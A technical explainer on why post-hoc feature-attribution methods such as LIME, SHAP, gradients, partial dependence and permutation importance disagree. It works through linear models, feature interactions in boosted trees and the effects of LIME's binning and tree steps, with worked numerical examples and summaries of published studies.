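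| Explainer | Attribution on a linear model | x₁ | x₂ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | wⱼ(xⱼ − meanⱼ) | 1.8 | 0.9 | x₁ |
| LIME, default | wⱼ(mean of own bin − average of other bins' means) | 2.0 | 1.0 | x₁ |
| LIME without binning | wⱼsⱼ | 1.15 | 1.73 | x₂ |
| Gradient | wⱼ | 2 | 3 | x₂ |

SHAP and default LIME rank x₁ above x₂ here because x₁'s value is unusually high. The gradient and LIME without binning rank x₂ first, as they would for every instance, because the model is more sensitive to it. All four correctly describe the same linear model. A study that switched off LIME's binning could find substantial disagreement between LIME and SHAP on logistic regression, caused by this setting rather than the model.

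We can also use the formulas to calculate how often the rankings match over all possible instances of this model. SHAP puts the two features in the same order as default LIME for 87.5% of instances, but in the same order as unbinned LIME for only 66.7%.

Most of the mismatches with default LIME occur when both values are in the middle two bins. LIME's attributions there always have magnitude 0.67 for x₁ and 1.0 for x₂, so it ranks x₂ first, even at a point like (0.4, 0.01) where SHAP gives 0.8 and 0.03. Rounding can also make LIME's attributions jump. Moving x₂ from −0.01 to 0.01 changes its LIME attribution from −1.0 to 1.0, while its SHAP attribution changes from −0.03 to 0.03.

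Rounding also makes the explanations differ for extreme values. On a linear model, SHAP's attribution grows in proportion to a value's distance from the mean, but LIME treats all values in the top quartile alike. An outlier can therefore dominate the SHAP explanation while LIME gives it no more weight than any other value in that quartile.

These results apply to logistic regression only if both explainers work on the log-odds, which LIME normally doesn't.

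### How LIME can lose a feature

The bracketed term in the default LIME formula can be zero, in which case the feature gets no attribution, however large its weight. If the feature is symmetric and split into an odd number of equal bins, this happens whenever the instance is in the middle bin, because the bins on either side balance out.

Suppose LIME uses five bins in the example above and x₂ is 0.15. The middle bin runs from −0.2 to 0.2 and has a mean of 0, and the other four means also average 0, so LIME's coefficient for x₂ is zero. If the weight of x₂ were 30 instead of 3, SHAP would give 4.5 to x₂ and 1.8 to x₁ at 0.9, but LIME would still give x₂ zero and rank it last.

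Garreau and von Luxburg showed this on a linear model with ten features, each uniformly distributed between −10 and 10. For the same instance, LIME gave the features clearly different coefficients with four bins, but all ten coefficients were close to zero with five.

The package's quartile and decile options create four and ten bins, so a user would normally need custom bins to get five. But a feature can end up with fewer than four bins if its training values can't be split properly.

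With LIME's default four bins, a skewed feature can also get a coefficient near zero. Suppose a feature has an exponential distribution, often used to model waiting times, with a mean of 1. Its third quartile runs from 0.69 to 1.39, and the average value within that bin equals the overall mean. After allowing for the way LIME draws values within bins, its coefficient there is about −0.09 times the weight, while SHAP's attribution ranges from −0.31 to 0.39 times the weight. LIME would therefore understate this feature for a quarter of all instances, whatever its weight, so skewed data can cause real disagreement on a linear model even with default settings.

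In the standard LIME package, the kernel width can't cause this kind of cancellation on a linear model, because it drops out of the formula. It could in the variant studied in *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), where a row's weight depends on its exact distance from the instance rather than on how many bins differ. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, that variant gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 at a width of 1, although the model's two weights are equal in size. At a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation.

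### Explainers as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a general account of why explainers disagree. They treat an explanation as a simple model g that imitates the original model f in some neighbourhood of the instance x₀. The best imitation is

g* = the g in G that minimises E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)], with ξ drawn from Z

G is the set of allowed simple models, usually linear ones. Z, the distribution of the random changes ξ made to the instance, defines the neighbourhood. The loss ℓ measures how poorly g approximates f, and it must be chosen so that its average is zero only when g and f match throughout the neighbourhood.

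Han and colleagues showed that eight explainers fit this description and differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss:

| Explainer | Changes made to the instance | What g has to match | Result on a linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Add vanishingly small random noise | Slopes | wⱼ |
| SmoothGrad | Add random noise | Slopes | wⱼ |
| C-LIME | Add random noise | Outputs | wⱼ |
| Gradient × input | Shrink all values very slightly | Slopes | wⱼxⱼ |
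| Integrated gradients | Shrink all values by a random factor | Slopes | wⱼxⱼ |
| LIME | Set random features to zero | Outputs | wⱼxⱼ |
| KernelSHAP | Set random features to zero, with Shapley weights | Outputs | wⱼxⱼ |
| Occlusion | Set one feature at a time to zero | Changes in output | wⱼxⱼ |

The LIME in this table replaces features with zero and doesn't use bins, unlike the default version for tabular data. This makes its attributions on a linear model identical to those of KernelSHAP with a baseline of zero. Han and colleagues point out that fitting a surrogate with binary inputs to a model with continuous inputs isn't true function approximation. In the worked example, binned LIME's surrogate predicts 2.25, the model's output at the centre of the bins, instead of 2.7.

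A linear model belongs to G, so a linear surrogate can fit it perfectly, and a perfect fit in one neighbourhood also holds everywhere else. Han and colleagues call this model recovery and recommend choosing explainers that achieve it. For continuous features, only the three explainers that add noise return the weights themselves. The other five return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, because their surrogates take the random change ξ as input instead of the changed instance. Dividing by the value recovers the weight, unless the value is zero.

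They tested this on a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of countries, using 100 test points. The gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the weights, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input returned each weight multiplied by its feature's value. A logistic regression on home-loan applications gave similar results. So even on linear models, the explainers formed two groups, with close agreement within each group but not between them.

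For models outside G, Han and colleagues prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. They define the distance between the model and the set of simple models as

d(f, G) = min over g in G of [ max over x of ℓ(f, g, x) ]

The quantity d(f, G) is the worst error of the best possible imitation. By the theorem, however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G). The proof takes as the new neighbourhood the straight line from the instance to the input where the explanation does worst. The explanation's error at that input is at least d(f, G), because even the best imitation has an error that large somewhere.

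For example, let f = x² for x between −1 and 1, and measure loss by the maximum absolute error. An explainer that covers the whole range would choose the flat line at 0.5, which is never off by more than 0.5. An explainer that uses the gradient at x = 0.9 would choose the line 1.8x − 0.81, which is accurate near that point but off by 3.61 at x = −1. For a linear model, d(f, G) is zero, so the theorem rules nothing out.

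The theorem explains why explainers can give different answers about a nonlinear model, but it doesn't establish whether their rankings will differ, because a surrogate's coefficients can change a lot without changing order. For example, if f = 10x₁³ + x₂ at the same instance, (0.9, 0.3), with the same uniform features, the gradient gives 24.3 and 1, while SHAP gives 7.29 and 0.3. The numbers are very different and the model is far from linear, but both methods rank x₁ first. The theorem also guarantees only that a bad neighbourhood exists, and the explainers in common use don't necessarily use it.

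A distance of zero also doesn't guarantee matching rankings, as the two groups in the table show. So we can't use d(f, G) to predict how much less LIME and SHAP will agree on a boosted model than on a linear one. The paper's experiments don't help either, because they cover only linear models and neural networks.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a local explanation tells us something about the model's function only if we can also assume that the function is simple or stable. In the worked example, someone who knows that the model is linear can divide SHAP's 1.8 and 0.9 by the feature values to recover the weights 2 and 3, which determine how the output changes everywhere. Without that knowledge, the same two numbers are compatible with infinitely many other models. This limits what an explanation reveals, but two uninformative explanations could still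 agree.

In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) used neural networks to test whether agreement rises steadily as a model becomes more linear. They first added a term to the training objective that rewards agreement between two gradient-based explainers. On housing data, this also raised agreement between explainers that weren't both in the objective. For example, the share of feature pairs that SmoothGrad and LIME ordered the same way rose from 56% to 79%. The networks also became more linear.

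They then made networks more linear with weight decay instead, which penalises large weights during training. On an electricity-price dataset, this reduced the error of a linear fit to the network's output by a similar amount, but agreement between explainers barely improved. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that linearity alone isn't enough to make explainers agree.

This is consistent with the formulas for linear models. The networks were closer to linear, but not fully linear, and some of the explainers, such as the gradient and gradient × input, can rank features differently even on a linear model. Schwarzschild and colleagues also measured linearity on flat slices through three real data points, while LIME and SHAP evaluate the model on artificial combinations of feature values that mostly lie outside those slices.

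Still, the result gives reason to doubt that distance from linearity explains the disagreement on trees. Schwarzschild and colleagues also describe explainers as agreeing strongly on XGBoost for many tabular datasets, even though its step-shaped predictions are far from linear.

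## How do feature interactions pull explanations apart?

Boosted trees usually contain interactions, and no single way of dividing an interaction among its features is correct. SHAP divides it equally, while default LIME leaves out nearly all of it. Linear models have no interactions, so this difference doesn't arise for them. In boosted trees, the difference can lead the two methods to rank different features first, but only if the interaction is large compared with the gap in importance between the features.

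### Splitting a model into parts

We can write any model as a constant, plus a function of each single feature, plus joint parts that depend on two or more features:

f(x) = h₀ + Σ hⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ hⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + …

This is a functional decomposition. There are many ways to write one, because we can move amounts from one part to another without changing the total. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, use a version based on background data:

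- h₀ is the average prediction over the background data.
- hⱼ is how far the average prediction moves when we fix feature j at the instance's value.
- hⱼₖ is how far it moves when we fix both j and k, minus hⱼ and hₖ.

Joint parts of three or more features follow the same pattern. This version includes only the joint parts needed to represent the model, so they are all zero for an additive model. Any nonzero joint part reflects a real interaction, which *Function Trees* (2024) defines as an effect that no sum of functions of fewer features can reproduce.

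In the toy model of disease risk, knowing about either fever or cough raises the expected risk from 20 to 40, and knowing about both raises it to 80. The one-feature parts are therefore 20 each. Subtracting them and the baseline of 20 from 80 leaves a joint part of 20.

Like SHAP's attributions, the sizes of the parts depend on the background data as well as the model.

### How three explainers divide a joint part

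Laberge and colleagues compare SHAP with partial dependence and permutation importance. Partial dependence is the average prediction with one feature fixed, so after subtracting the overall average, it is exactly hⱼ. Permutation importance measures what happens when random values replace a feature's real ones. It is usually a single score for the whole dataset, based on how much the model's error grows. To compare it with the others, Laberge and colleagues use the change in the prediction instead, which also gives an attribution for each instance:

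- Partial dependence: hⱼ
- SHAP: hⱼ + ½ Σ hⱼₖ + ⅓ Σ hⱼₖₗ + …
- Permutation importance: hⱼ + Σ hⱼₖ + Σ hⱼₖₗ + …

Partial dependence leaves out interaction effects. Permutation importance credits each feature in an interaction with the whole effect, because shuffling any one feature's values destroys that effect.

SHAP splits a joint part equally because it averages over the orders in which features can be added. The joint part of two features appears only when both are known, so the feature added second gets all of it. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so it gets half of the joint part on average. When three features share a joint part, each gets a third because it comes last in a third of the orders. For the patient with fever and cough, each symptom gets 20 from partial dependence, 30 from SHAP and 40 from permutation importance.

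Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, point out that feature interactions make SHAP values ambiguous. The same value can come from a one-feature effect or from several interactions. A feature can even get a value of zero while taking part in several interactions, because effects with opposite signs can cancel out.

Symptoms in the toy model always tie, so it can't show a change in ranking. A boosted model with two trees can:

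f(x) = sign(x₁) + 1.5 · sign(x₂) · sign(x₃)

Suppose a boosted model has two trees. One splits on x₁ and returns −1 or 1. The other splits on x₂ and then x₃, and returns 1.5 if they have the same sign and −1.5 if they don't. The features are independent and symmetric around zero, and all three are positive in the instance being explained. Fixing only x₂ or only x₃ doesn't change the average prediction, because the other is equally likely to be positive or negative. The effect of x₂ and x₃ is therefore entirely joint.

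| Explainer | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SHAP | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Permutation importance | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

SHAP ranks x₁ first, but permutation importance ranks it last. Only SHAP's attributions add up to 2.5, the difference between this prediction and the average prediction of zero. Partial dependence leaves out the interaction's contribution, and permutation importance counts it twice, once for each feature involved.

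The result depends on the size of the interaction. If we replace 1.5 with a number below 1, all three explainers rank x₁ first. Between 1 and 2, only permutation importance ranks x₂ and x₃ first. Above 2, SHAP does too, and only partial dependence still ranks x₁ first.

Most real interactions are less pure than the one in this example. Boosting chooses one split at a time, and splitting on x₂ alone would barely reduce the error here. Trees more easily find interactions between features that also have effects of their own, such as fever and cough.

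### Why default LIME resembles partial dependence

With a very wide kernel, LIME compares the model's average output when feature j stays in the instance's bin with its overall average output. This is partial dependence averaged over that bin, multiplied by 4/3 when there are four bins. The only other difference is that LIME draws the remaining features independently, while partial dependence usually takes them from real background rows.

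LIME's default kernel isn't infinitely wide, so a little of each joint part gets through. We can work out how much from the exact formula that Garreau and von Luxburg derived. In a large sample, it is equivalent to

βⱼ = 4/3 · [ hⱼ + r Σ hⱼₖ + r² Σ hⱼₖₗ + … ]

with r = (1 − q)/(1 + 3q) and q = exp(−1/2ν²)

Each part is averaged over the instance's bins, using LIME's artificial rows as the background data. A row's weight falls by a factor q for each additional feature outside the instance's bin. If all rows had equal weight, hⱼₖ would average to zero over the four bins of feature k. The kernel gives slightly more weight to the instance's own bin, so a fraction r of hⱼₖ remains.

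At a width of 0.75√d, r is 7.9% with three features, 2.3% with ten and 1.1% with 20. The table shows how much of each part goes to a single feature when there are ten. It leaves out LIME's binning and its factor of 4/3, which doesn't affect the ranking.

| Explainer | One-feature part | Joint part of two features | Joint part of three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
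| LIME, default | 100% | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| SHAP | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| Permutation importance | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The toy model has two bins per feature, so 4/3 becomes 2 and r becomes (1 − q)/(1 + q), or 0.2186. LIME's attribution for each symptom is then 2 × (20 + 0.2186 × 20) = 48.7, as before.

Because LIME nearly ignores interactions between features, a feature's attribution depends almost entirely on which bin its value falls into. With four bins, LIME gives each feature roughly one of four attributions across the whole dataset, apart from sampling noise. SHAP can give two people with the same income different attributions for income because their other features differ.

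With 111 features and default settings, LIME would give each feature only 0.2% of the part of a prediction that depends on two features jointly, which may help explain why its explanations varied so little in the fraud study by Jesus and colleagues.

The formula also gives a test for interactions. The kernel width affects LIME's coefficients only through r, which multiplies only joint parts, so if the coefficients change with the width by more than sampling noise, the model must contain interactions. Garreau and von Luxburg found a feature in a wine-quality model whose coefficient changed sign as they varied the width. That can happen when a feature's one-feature part and joint parts have opposite signs.

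### When LIME and SHAP rank features differently

In the two-tree example, LIME's attributions for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1.33, 0.16 and 0.16, while SHAP's are 1, 0.75 and 0.75. The values for x₂ and x₃ differ a lot, but both methods rank x₁ first and tie the other two. If we raise the size of the interaction from 1.5 to 2.5, LIME gives 1.33, 0.26 and 0.26, and SHAP gives 1, 1.25 and 1.25. LIME still ranks x₁ first, but SHAP now ranks it below x₂ and x₃.

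Suppose that feature A has no interactions, that feature B contributes to the prediction both alone and jointly with feature C, and that all these contributions are positive. LIME ranks A and B almost entirely by what each contributes alone, while SHAP also adds half of the joint contribution to B. If A contributes more alone, SHAP reverses the order only when the joint contribution is more than twice A's lead over B. A weak interaction can therefore swap the two features only if their individual contributions are similar.

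If A and B interact only with each other, SHAP adds the same amount to both, which can't change their order when all the parts are positive. So the rankings can differ only if there is a third feature or the parts have different signs. That is why LIME and SHAP both ranked cough first in the version of the toy model where cough adds 10 to the risk by itself.

In a random forest that Laberge and colleagues trained to predict hourly bike rentals in Washington, the features "hour" and "working day" interact strongly. The effect of the hour peaks at rush hours on working days and in the afternoon on other days. A working day therefore raises the prediction at some hours and lowers it at others, and its average effect is close to zero. As a result, partial dependence gives "working day" no importance, while permutation importance ranks it second of the ten features and SHAP ranks it fourth.

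Default LIME should give this feature almost no attribution because its partial dependence is flat. Laberge and colleagues didn't run LIME, so this is a prediction from the formula.

### A theorem and its limits

Laberge and colleagues prove that partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance can disagree only if the model has interactions. They measure disagreement as the squared distance between two lists of attributions, averaged over the data. All three methods include the same term hⱼ, the effect of feature j alone, in that feature's attribution. Subtracting one list from another cancels this term and leaves only interaction terms.

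If the features are independent, each joint part of m features adds its variance, multiplied by a weight that depends on the pair of explainers:

| Pair of explainers | Weight | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence and SHAP | 1/m | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| SHAP and permutation importance | (m − 1)²/m | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Partial dependence and permutation importance | m | 2 | 4 |

When features are correlated, the formula also contains products of different joint parts, but still no one-feature parts, so the distance is zero if the model is additive.

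The theorem requires all three explainers to use the same background data. If SHAP uses one set of reference rows and partial dependence uses another, their explanations can differ even for a linear model.

It also concerns distances, not rankings, because Laberge and colleagues found guarantees about ranks extremely difficult to obtain. In the two-tree example, SHAP is the same squared distance, 1.125, from both partial dependence and permutation importance. Yet SHAP ranks the features in the same order as partial dependence (a Spearman correlation of 1) and in the opposite order to permutation importance (a correlation of −1). A distance of zero guarantees identical rankings, but we can infer little from a positive distance about how much the rankings differ.

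LIME isn't covered either. The link to partial dependence shows that interactions affect LIME and SHAP differently, but not that the two agree without interactions. Binning can make them disagree even on a linear model, and a tree's steps can do the same on an additive model. Laberge and colleagues left out accumulated local effects, another explainer, because its binning can also cause disagreement unrelated to interactions.

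SHAP is reliable on additive models. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that it recovers the model's function for each feature up to a constant, even when features are correlated, as long as it samples the absent features independently of the known ones. They also trained an additive model to predict which commuters travel for more than 20 minutes. For the feature they plotted, the KernelSHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's stepped curve.

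### How much interaction do boosted trees contain?

Bordt and von Luxburg measure this with the average degree of interaction. They split each prediction into parts and average the number of features per part, weighting each part by the magnitude of its contribution to the prediction. An additive model scores 1. The two-tree example scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 1.5)/(1 + 1.5) = 1.6.

One study compared an additive model, XGBoost, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training examples. The four datasets had at most ten features, because the calculation covers every subset of features. The degree of interaction varied widely between models and datasets. The study describes boosted trees as lying between additive models and functions made up entirely of interactions, but plots the scores without listing them.

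The additive model was often nearly as accurate as the others, but the others may still have had many interactions, because a model can contain more interactions than it needs to be accurate. The nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, had a very high degree of interaction and tended to be less accurate than the additive model.

Laberge and colleagues give figures for individual pairs of features in random forests and boosted trees. Their index credits each pair with its joint part and a share of any larger joint part that includes it, then averages the square over the data. These are the highest values for each dataset:

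| Dataset | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| Bank marketing | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| Credit default | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| Robot arm | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| Adult income | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| California housing | 0.013 | 0.092 |

Interactions are about as strong in random forests as in boosted trees on five of the six datasets. The exception is California housing, where the interaction between latitude and longitude is about seven times stronger in the boosted trees. The similarity on the other five fits Krishna and colleagues' finding that explanations disagreed about equally for the two types of model, although they used different datasets. If interactions are a major cause of disagreement, we should expect the problem in tree models generally, not just boosted ones.

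### Removing interactions by splitting the data

A model can have strong interactions overall but be almost additive within parts of the data. In the toy model, fever matters only for patients with a cough. The model is additive among patients with a cough and among those without, so one split on cough removes the interaction. Partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance all give 40 to fever and 0 to cough if we explain the patient with both symptoms using only coughing patients as background data.

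Laberge and colleagues automate this with FD-Trees (functional decomposition trees). These are decision trees that divide the data into regions where an existing model is closer to additive:

1. Take a sample of the data (600 rows in the experiments) and calculate how the model's prediction changes when one row's value for a feature replaces another's.
2. Find the features with the strongest interactions, and consider splits only on those.
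3. Try each possible threshold, and choose the split that leaves the least interaction in the two halves combined.
4. Repeat within each half, up to a chosen depth.
5. Explain each instance using only background rows from its own region.

Three measures of the remaining interaction were tested. The first is the squared error of the model's best-known additive summary, h₀ + Σ hⱼ. The second is the distance between partial dependence and permutation importance. The third comes from GADGET, an earlier method for splitting data into regions.

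For each of the six datasets, they trained five random forests and five boosted models with different random seeds. They then fitted nine FD-Trees to each of the 60 models, one for each combination of the three measures and depths of 1, 2 and 3, for 540 in total.

The distance between explanations can shrink without their agreement improving. Predictions within a small region tend to be similar, so all the attributions shrink, and the distances shrink with them. Even random splits reduced disagreement. Laberge and colleagues therefore also compared FD-Trees with ordinary regression trees fitted to the model's predictions. These regression trees make the predictions within each region as similar as possible.

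FD-Trees reduced disagreement significantly more than either alternative. The regression trees produced the smallest attributions but not the smallest disagreement, so smaller attributions can't explain the whole improvement.

The choice of measure mattered less. Laberge and colleagues compared the three measures on each dataset, separately for explanations of individual predictions and of the whole model. They found a significant difference in seven of these 12 comparisons, and in all seven the distance between partial dependence and permutation importance gave the best result. In the other five, p-values ranged from 0.06 to 0.7. These tests pool random forests with boosted trees, so they don't show whether splitting helped one type more.

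The examples with boosted trees show what the splits remove:

- **California housing:** A depth-2 tree split only on latitude and longitude. It put Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and San Jose in four separate regions, and disagreement between SHAP and partial dependence fell greatly.
- **Credit default:** The first split separated clients who paid late in September from those who didn't. A late payment in August raised the predicted risk in one group and lowered it in the other.
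- **Bank marketing:** The first split depended on whether the bank had recorded how it contacted the client. This resolved the disagreement about that feature, but the explainers still disagreed about the month and day of the call.

Explanations for the robot arm clearly disagreed even with eight regions. The arm's joint angles interact strongly, and one angle's effect often reverses when another changes sign.

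This experiment shows that a few simple splits can remove much of the disagreement among the three explainers in real tree models. It doesn't test whether interactions cause the disagreement, because the theorem already proves that they do. Whether the same splits would bring LIME closer to SHAP is still unknown.

Splitting also changes the group that a patient is compared with. In the toy model, cough gets zero attribution after the split because the patient is now compared only with other coughing patients. Someone who wants to know why this patient has a higher risk than the average person still needs an explanation that includes cough. Restricting the background data can also weaken correlations between features, so the splits don't isolate the effect of interactions. *GRANITE* (2026) extends the method to choose regions that reduce feature dependence as well.

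### Training a model so that explainers agree

Schwarzschild and colleagues changed the model instead of the background data. In their method, consensus training, a neural network's loss includes a term that rewards agreement between gradient and integrated gradients explanations. The explainers must be differentiable, which rules out standard LIME. The agreement term combines Pearson correlation with Spearman correlation, which is computed from a smooth approximation of the ranks.

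LIME and SHAP weren't part of the training objective, but they also agreed more on all three test datasets. The share of feature pairs that they put in the same order rose as the agreement term got more weight. The cost in accuracy was small when the agreement term and the usual objective had equal weight:

| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary network | Network with consensus training |
|---|---|---|---|
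| Bank marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% |
| California housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% |
| Electricity prices | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% |

Better agreement didn't always come with better explanations. Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to the data and counted how often an explainer ranked at least one of them among its top five features. For SHAP explanations, consensus training reduced this rate from 16.0% to 9.5% on electricity prices but increased it from 8.7% to 20.4% on California housing.

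Laberge and colleagues consider the networks' increased linearity consistent with their theorem, since a linear model is additive. Weight decay also made networks more linear, but it barely improved agreement, even though the strongest setting cut accuracy on electricity prices from 81.3% to 76.9%.

A network can become more linear by losing interactions or by having its one-feature functions become straighter, and Schwarzschild and colleagues' measure of linearity doesn't distinguish between the two. One possible explanation is that weight decay mainly straightened the one-feature functions while consensus training removed interactions, but they didn't measure interactions, so this is only a guess. Their results show that training can raise LIME–SHAP agreement, but not that it does so by removing interactions.

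### Tree depth as a control

Limiting tree depth is a more direct way to control interactions in boosted trees. Each leaf covers a region bounded only in the features tested on the path to that leaf. A tree of depth d tests at most d features on any path, so it can't contain an interaction among more than d features. Adding more trees doesn't raise this limit, because summing functions that each involve at most d features can't create an interaction among more than d.

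*Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) rewrites boosted trees as a functional decomposition, a sum of parts that each depend on a particular set of features. It assigns each leaf to a part according to the distinct features on its path. A leaf whose path tests only income belongs to the income part, while a leaf whose path tests income and debt belongs to their joint part. Boosted one-split trees are therefore an additive model, and trees of depth 2 add only interactions between pairs of features.

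Tree depth sets only an upper limit on how many features can interact. A tree of depth 2 that splits only on income has no interactions. XGBoost's default depth of 6 allows interactions among up to six features, but a model trained on the data may not contain any that large. *Functional Decomposition and Estimation of Irreversibility in Time Series via Machine Learning* (2024) notes that XGBoost users can also control interactions more precisely by constraining which features may interact.

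One-split trees are additive only on the scale where the model sums them, which for a yes/no outcome is normally log-odds. Suppose the log-odds start at −4 and two features can each add 2. The probability is 1.8% with neither feature, 11.9% with one and 50% with both. A feature therefore adds 10 percentage points alone and 38 when the other is present. LIME normally explains probabilities, which in this case contain an interaction that doesn't exist in the log-odds. The same is true of logistic regression.

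A similar issue arises in *Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression* (2021), which uses separate sets of trees to predict the scale and shape of a distribution's tail. One-split trees make each parameter additive in the features, but a quantile calculated from both may not be. The paper recommends a tree depth of at most 3, partly because larger interactions are hard to interpret.

A direct test would train boosted models of different depths on the same data and measure how closely LIME and SHAP agree when explaining each model's log-odds. Two studies vary tree depth, but for other purposes. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) varies the depth of random forests trained on credit data. It compares each explainer's results before and after retraining on slightly altered data, but doesn't compare LIME with SHAP on the same model. *Tree Ensemble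 Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (2025) varies depth to test how accurately its algorithm estimates a model's decomposition.

Varying tree depth wouldn't isolate the effect of interactions perfectly, because deeper trees also fit the data differently and can have more steps. The one-split models would give the clearest evidence. If LIME and SHAP disagreed about these models' log-odds as much as they do about those of deeper trees, interactions couldn't be the main cause.

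## What do the steps in a tree's predictions do to explanations?

Boosted one-split trees have no interactions on the scale where the model adds the trees up, but their predictions still jump at every threshold. A jump inside one of LIME's bins can make LIME and SHAP give the same feature opposite signs. This affects only instances near the jump, and an experiment that made one feature's steps coarser barely changed the feature rankings. Steps are probably a minor cause of disagreement about rankings, although the best evidence comes from a random forest, not boosted trees.

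### A model with one step

Suppose a model has one feature x, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and predicts 10 when x exceeds 0.6 and 0 otherwise. A fifth of instances lie above the threshold, so the average prediction is 2. SHAP's attribution is therefore 0 − 2 = −2 at x = 0.55 and 10 − 2 = 8 at x = 0.65.

Default LIME can't tell these two instances apart, because both lie in the top quartile bin, which runs from 0.5 to 1. If LIME drew values uniformly within each bin, 80% of the draws in the top bin would exceed 0.6. The average output would be 8 in that bin and 0 in the other three, so LIME would give x an attribution of 8 at both points. (LIME actually uses a truncated normal distribution, which favours the middle of the bin and raises the figure to about 8.8. The binned examples below keep the uniform simplification.)

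| Value of x | Prediction | SHAP | Default LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0 | −2 | −2.7 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 | −2 | 8 |
| Above 0.6 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

The signs differ for the 5% of instances between 0.5 and 0.6. Interactions can't be responsible, because the model has only one feature.

When predictions follow a straight line, the width of the bin limits this kind of error. A line that goes from 0 to 10 over the same range rises by 2.5 within a quartile bin, so no prediction is more than 1.25 away from its bin's average. With the step, the prediction at 0.55 is 8 away from its bin's average.

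Finer bins also help less with a step than with a line. Deciles reduce the largest gap on the line from 1.25 to 0.5. They remove the error in the step example, but only because the threshold, 0.6, is a border between two deciles. If the threshold were 0.7, in the middle of a decile bin, LIME would give 3.9 at x = 0.65, where SHAP gives −1.5. With finer bins, a step can affect fewer instances, but the error for those instances can still be large.

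A second feature shows what this does to rankings. Let x₂ have the same distribution and a straight-line effect:

f = 10·1[x₁ > 0.6] + 5x₂

At (0.55, 0.75), SHAP gives −2 to x₁ and 3.75 to x₂, so x₂ ranks first. LIME gives them 8 and 5, so x₁ ranks first. But the two explainers rank the features in the same order on 89.5% of all possible instances, slightly more than the 87.5% for the linear model 2x₁ + 3x₂ in the earlier example. The step causes 3 of the 10.5 percentage points of disagreement, and LIME's rounding of x₂ causes the other 7.5. So a large step can badly distort some explanations without making average agreement worse than on a linear model.

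### LIME's formula for a box

LIME's coefficients for a sum of functions are the sums of its coefficients for each function, apart from sampling noise. Since a tree model is a sum of boxes, we can find LIME's coefficients for the whole model by applying a formula for one box to each box and adding the results.

Garreau and von Luxburg derived this formula. The bins of all the features together form a grid, and we first cut each box along the grid lines so that every piece A lies in a single cell. For a piece of height 1, with p bins per feature and d features, LIME's coefficient for feature j approaches

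βⱼ = I(A) · qᵏ / (1 + (p − 1)q)ᵈ⁻¹ if the instance shares A's bin on feature j

βⱼ = −I(A) · qᵏ⁻¹ / [(p − 1) · (1 + (p − 1)q)ᵈ⁻¹] if it doesn't

Here I(A) is the share of rows drawn in that cell that land inside A, and k is the number of features on which the instance's bin differs from A's. As before, q = exp(−1/2ν²), where ν is the kernel width. To explain a whole tree, we multiply each piece's coefficient by the value of its leaf and add the results.

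The formula uses only the instance's bins, so LIME's explanation is the same whether the instance lies just inside or just outside the box's real border. TreeSHAP uses the real borders. On a tree model, both explanations therefore change in jumps, but SHAP's jumps occur at the model's thresholds and LIME's at the borders of its own bins.

To check the formula, Garreau and von Luxburg trained two depth-3 trees with CART, a standard tree-building algorithm, on data drawn uniformly between −10 and 10. One tree predicted the sum of the features and the other the sum of their squares. They ran default LIME 100 times on each tree, and the coefficients matched the formula.

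Garreau and von Luxburg then showed how LIME can mislead. They trained a tree with two features on a function that is flat except for one bump, and used LIME to explain the tree's predictions at three points. One point was near the bump, and the other two were far from it but in the same bin as the bump on the first feature. LIME gave the first feature a large positive coefficient at all three points, even though the model is flat around the distant two. They consider this undesirable in a local explanation, but expect it to be less visible with many features, because an instance is then less likely to line up with a bump.

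It is tempting to blame the tree's steps for this, but the real cause is the interaction. Suppose a box of height 10 exactly fills one cell of a four-by-four grid on uniform data, so that no step falls inside a bin. We explain a point that shares the box's bin on x₁ but not on x₂, where the prediction is 0:

| Explainer | x₁ | x₂ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, default | 2.2 | −1.1 | x₁ |
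| SHAP | 0.9 | −1.6 | x₂ |

SHAP also gives x₁ a positive attribution at this point, because the right value of x₁ raises the expected prediction when x₂ is unknown. The rankings differ because SHAP assigns half of the joint part to each feature and LIME assigns much less. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same artefact on a smooth, bell-shaped bump, which has no steps.

### Steps without binning

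With binning switched off, LIME's coefficients are slopes, and a tree model's slope is zero everywhere except at its thresholds. If no threshold separates the artificial rows that carry weight in LIME's fit, every feature gets a coefficient of zero. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues make this point about random forests in *S-LIME* (2022), and call such explanations mathematically consistent but useless because they are too local.

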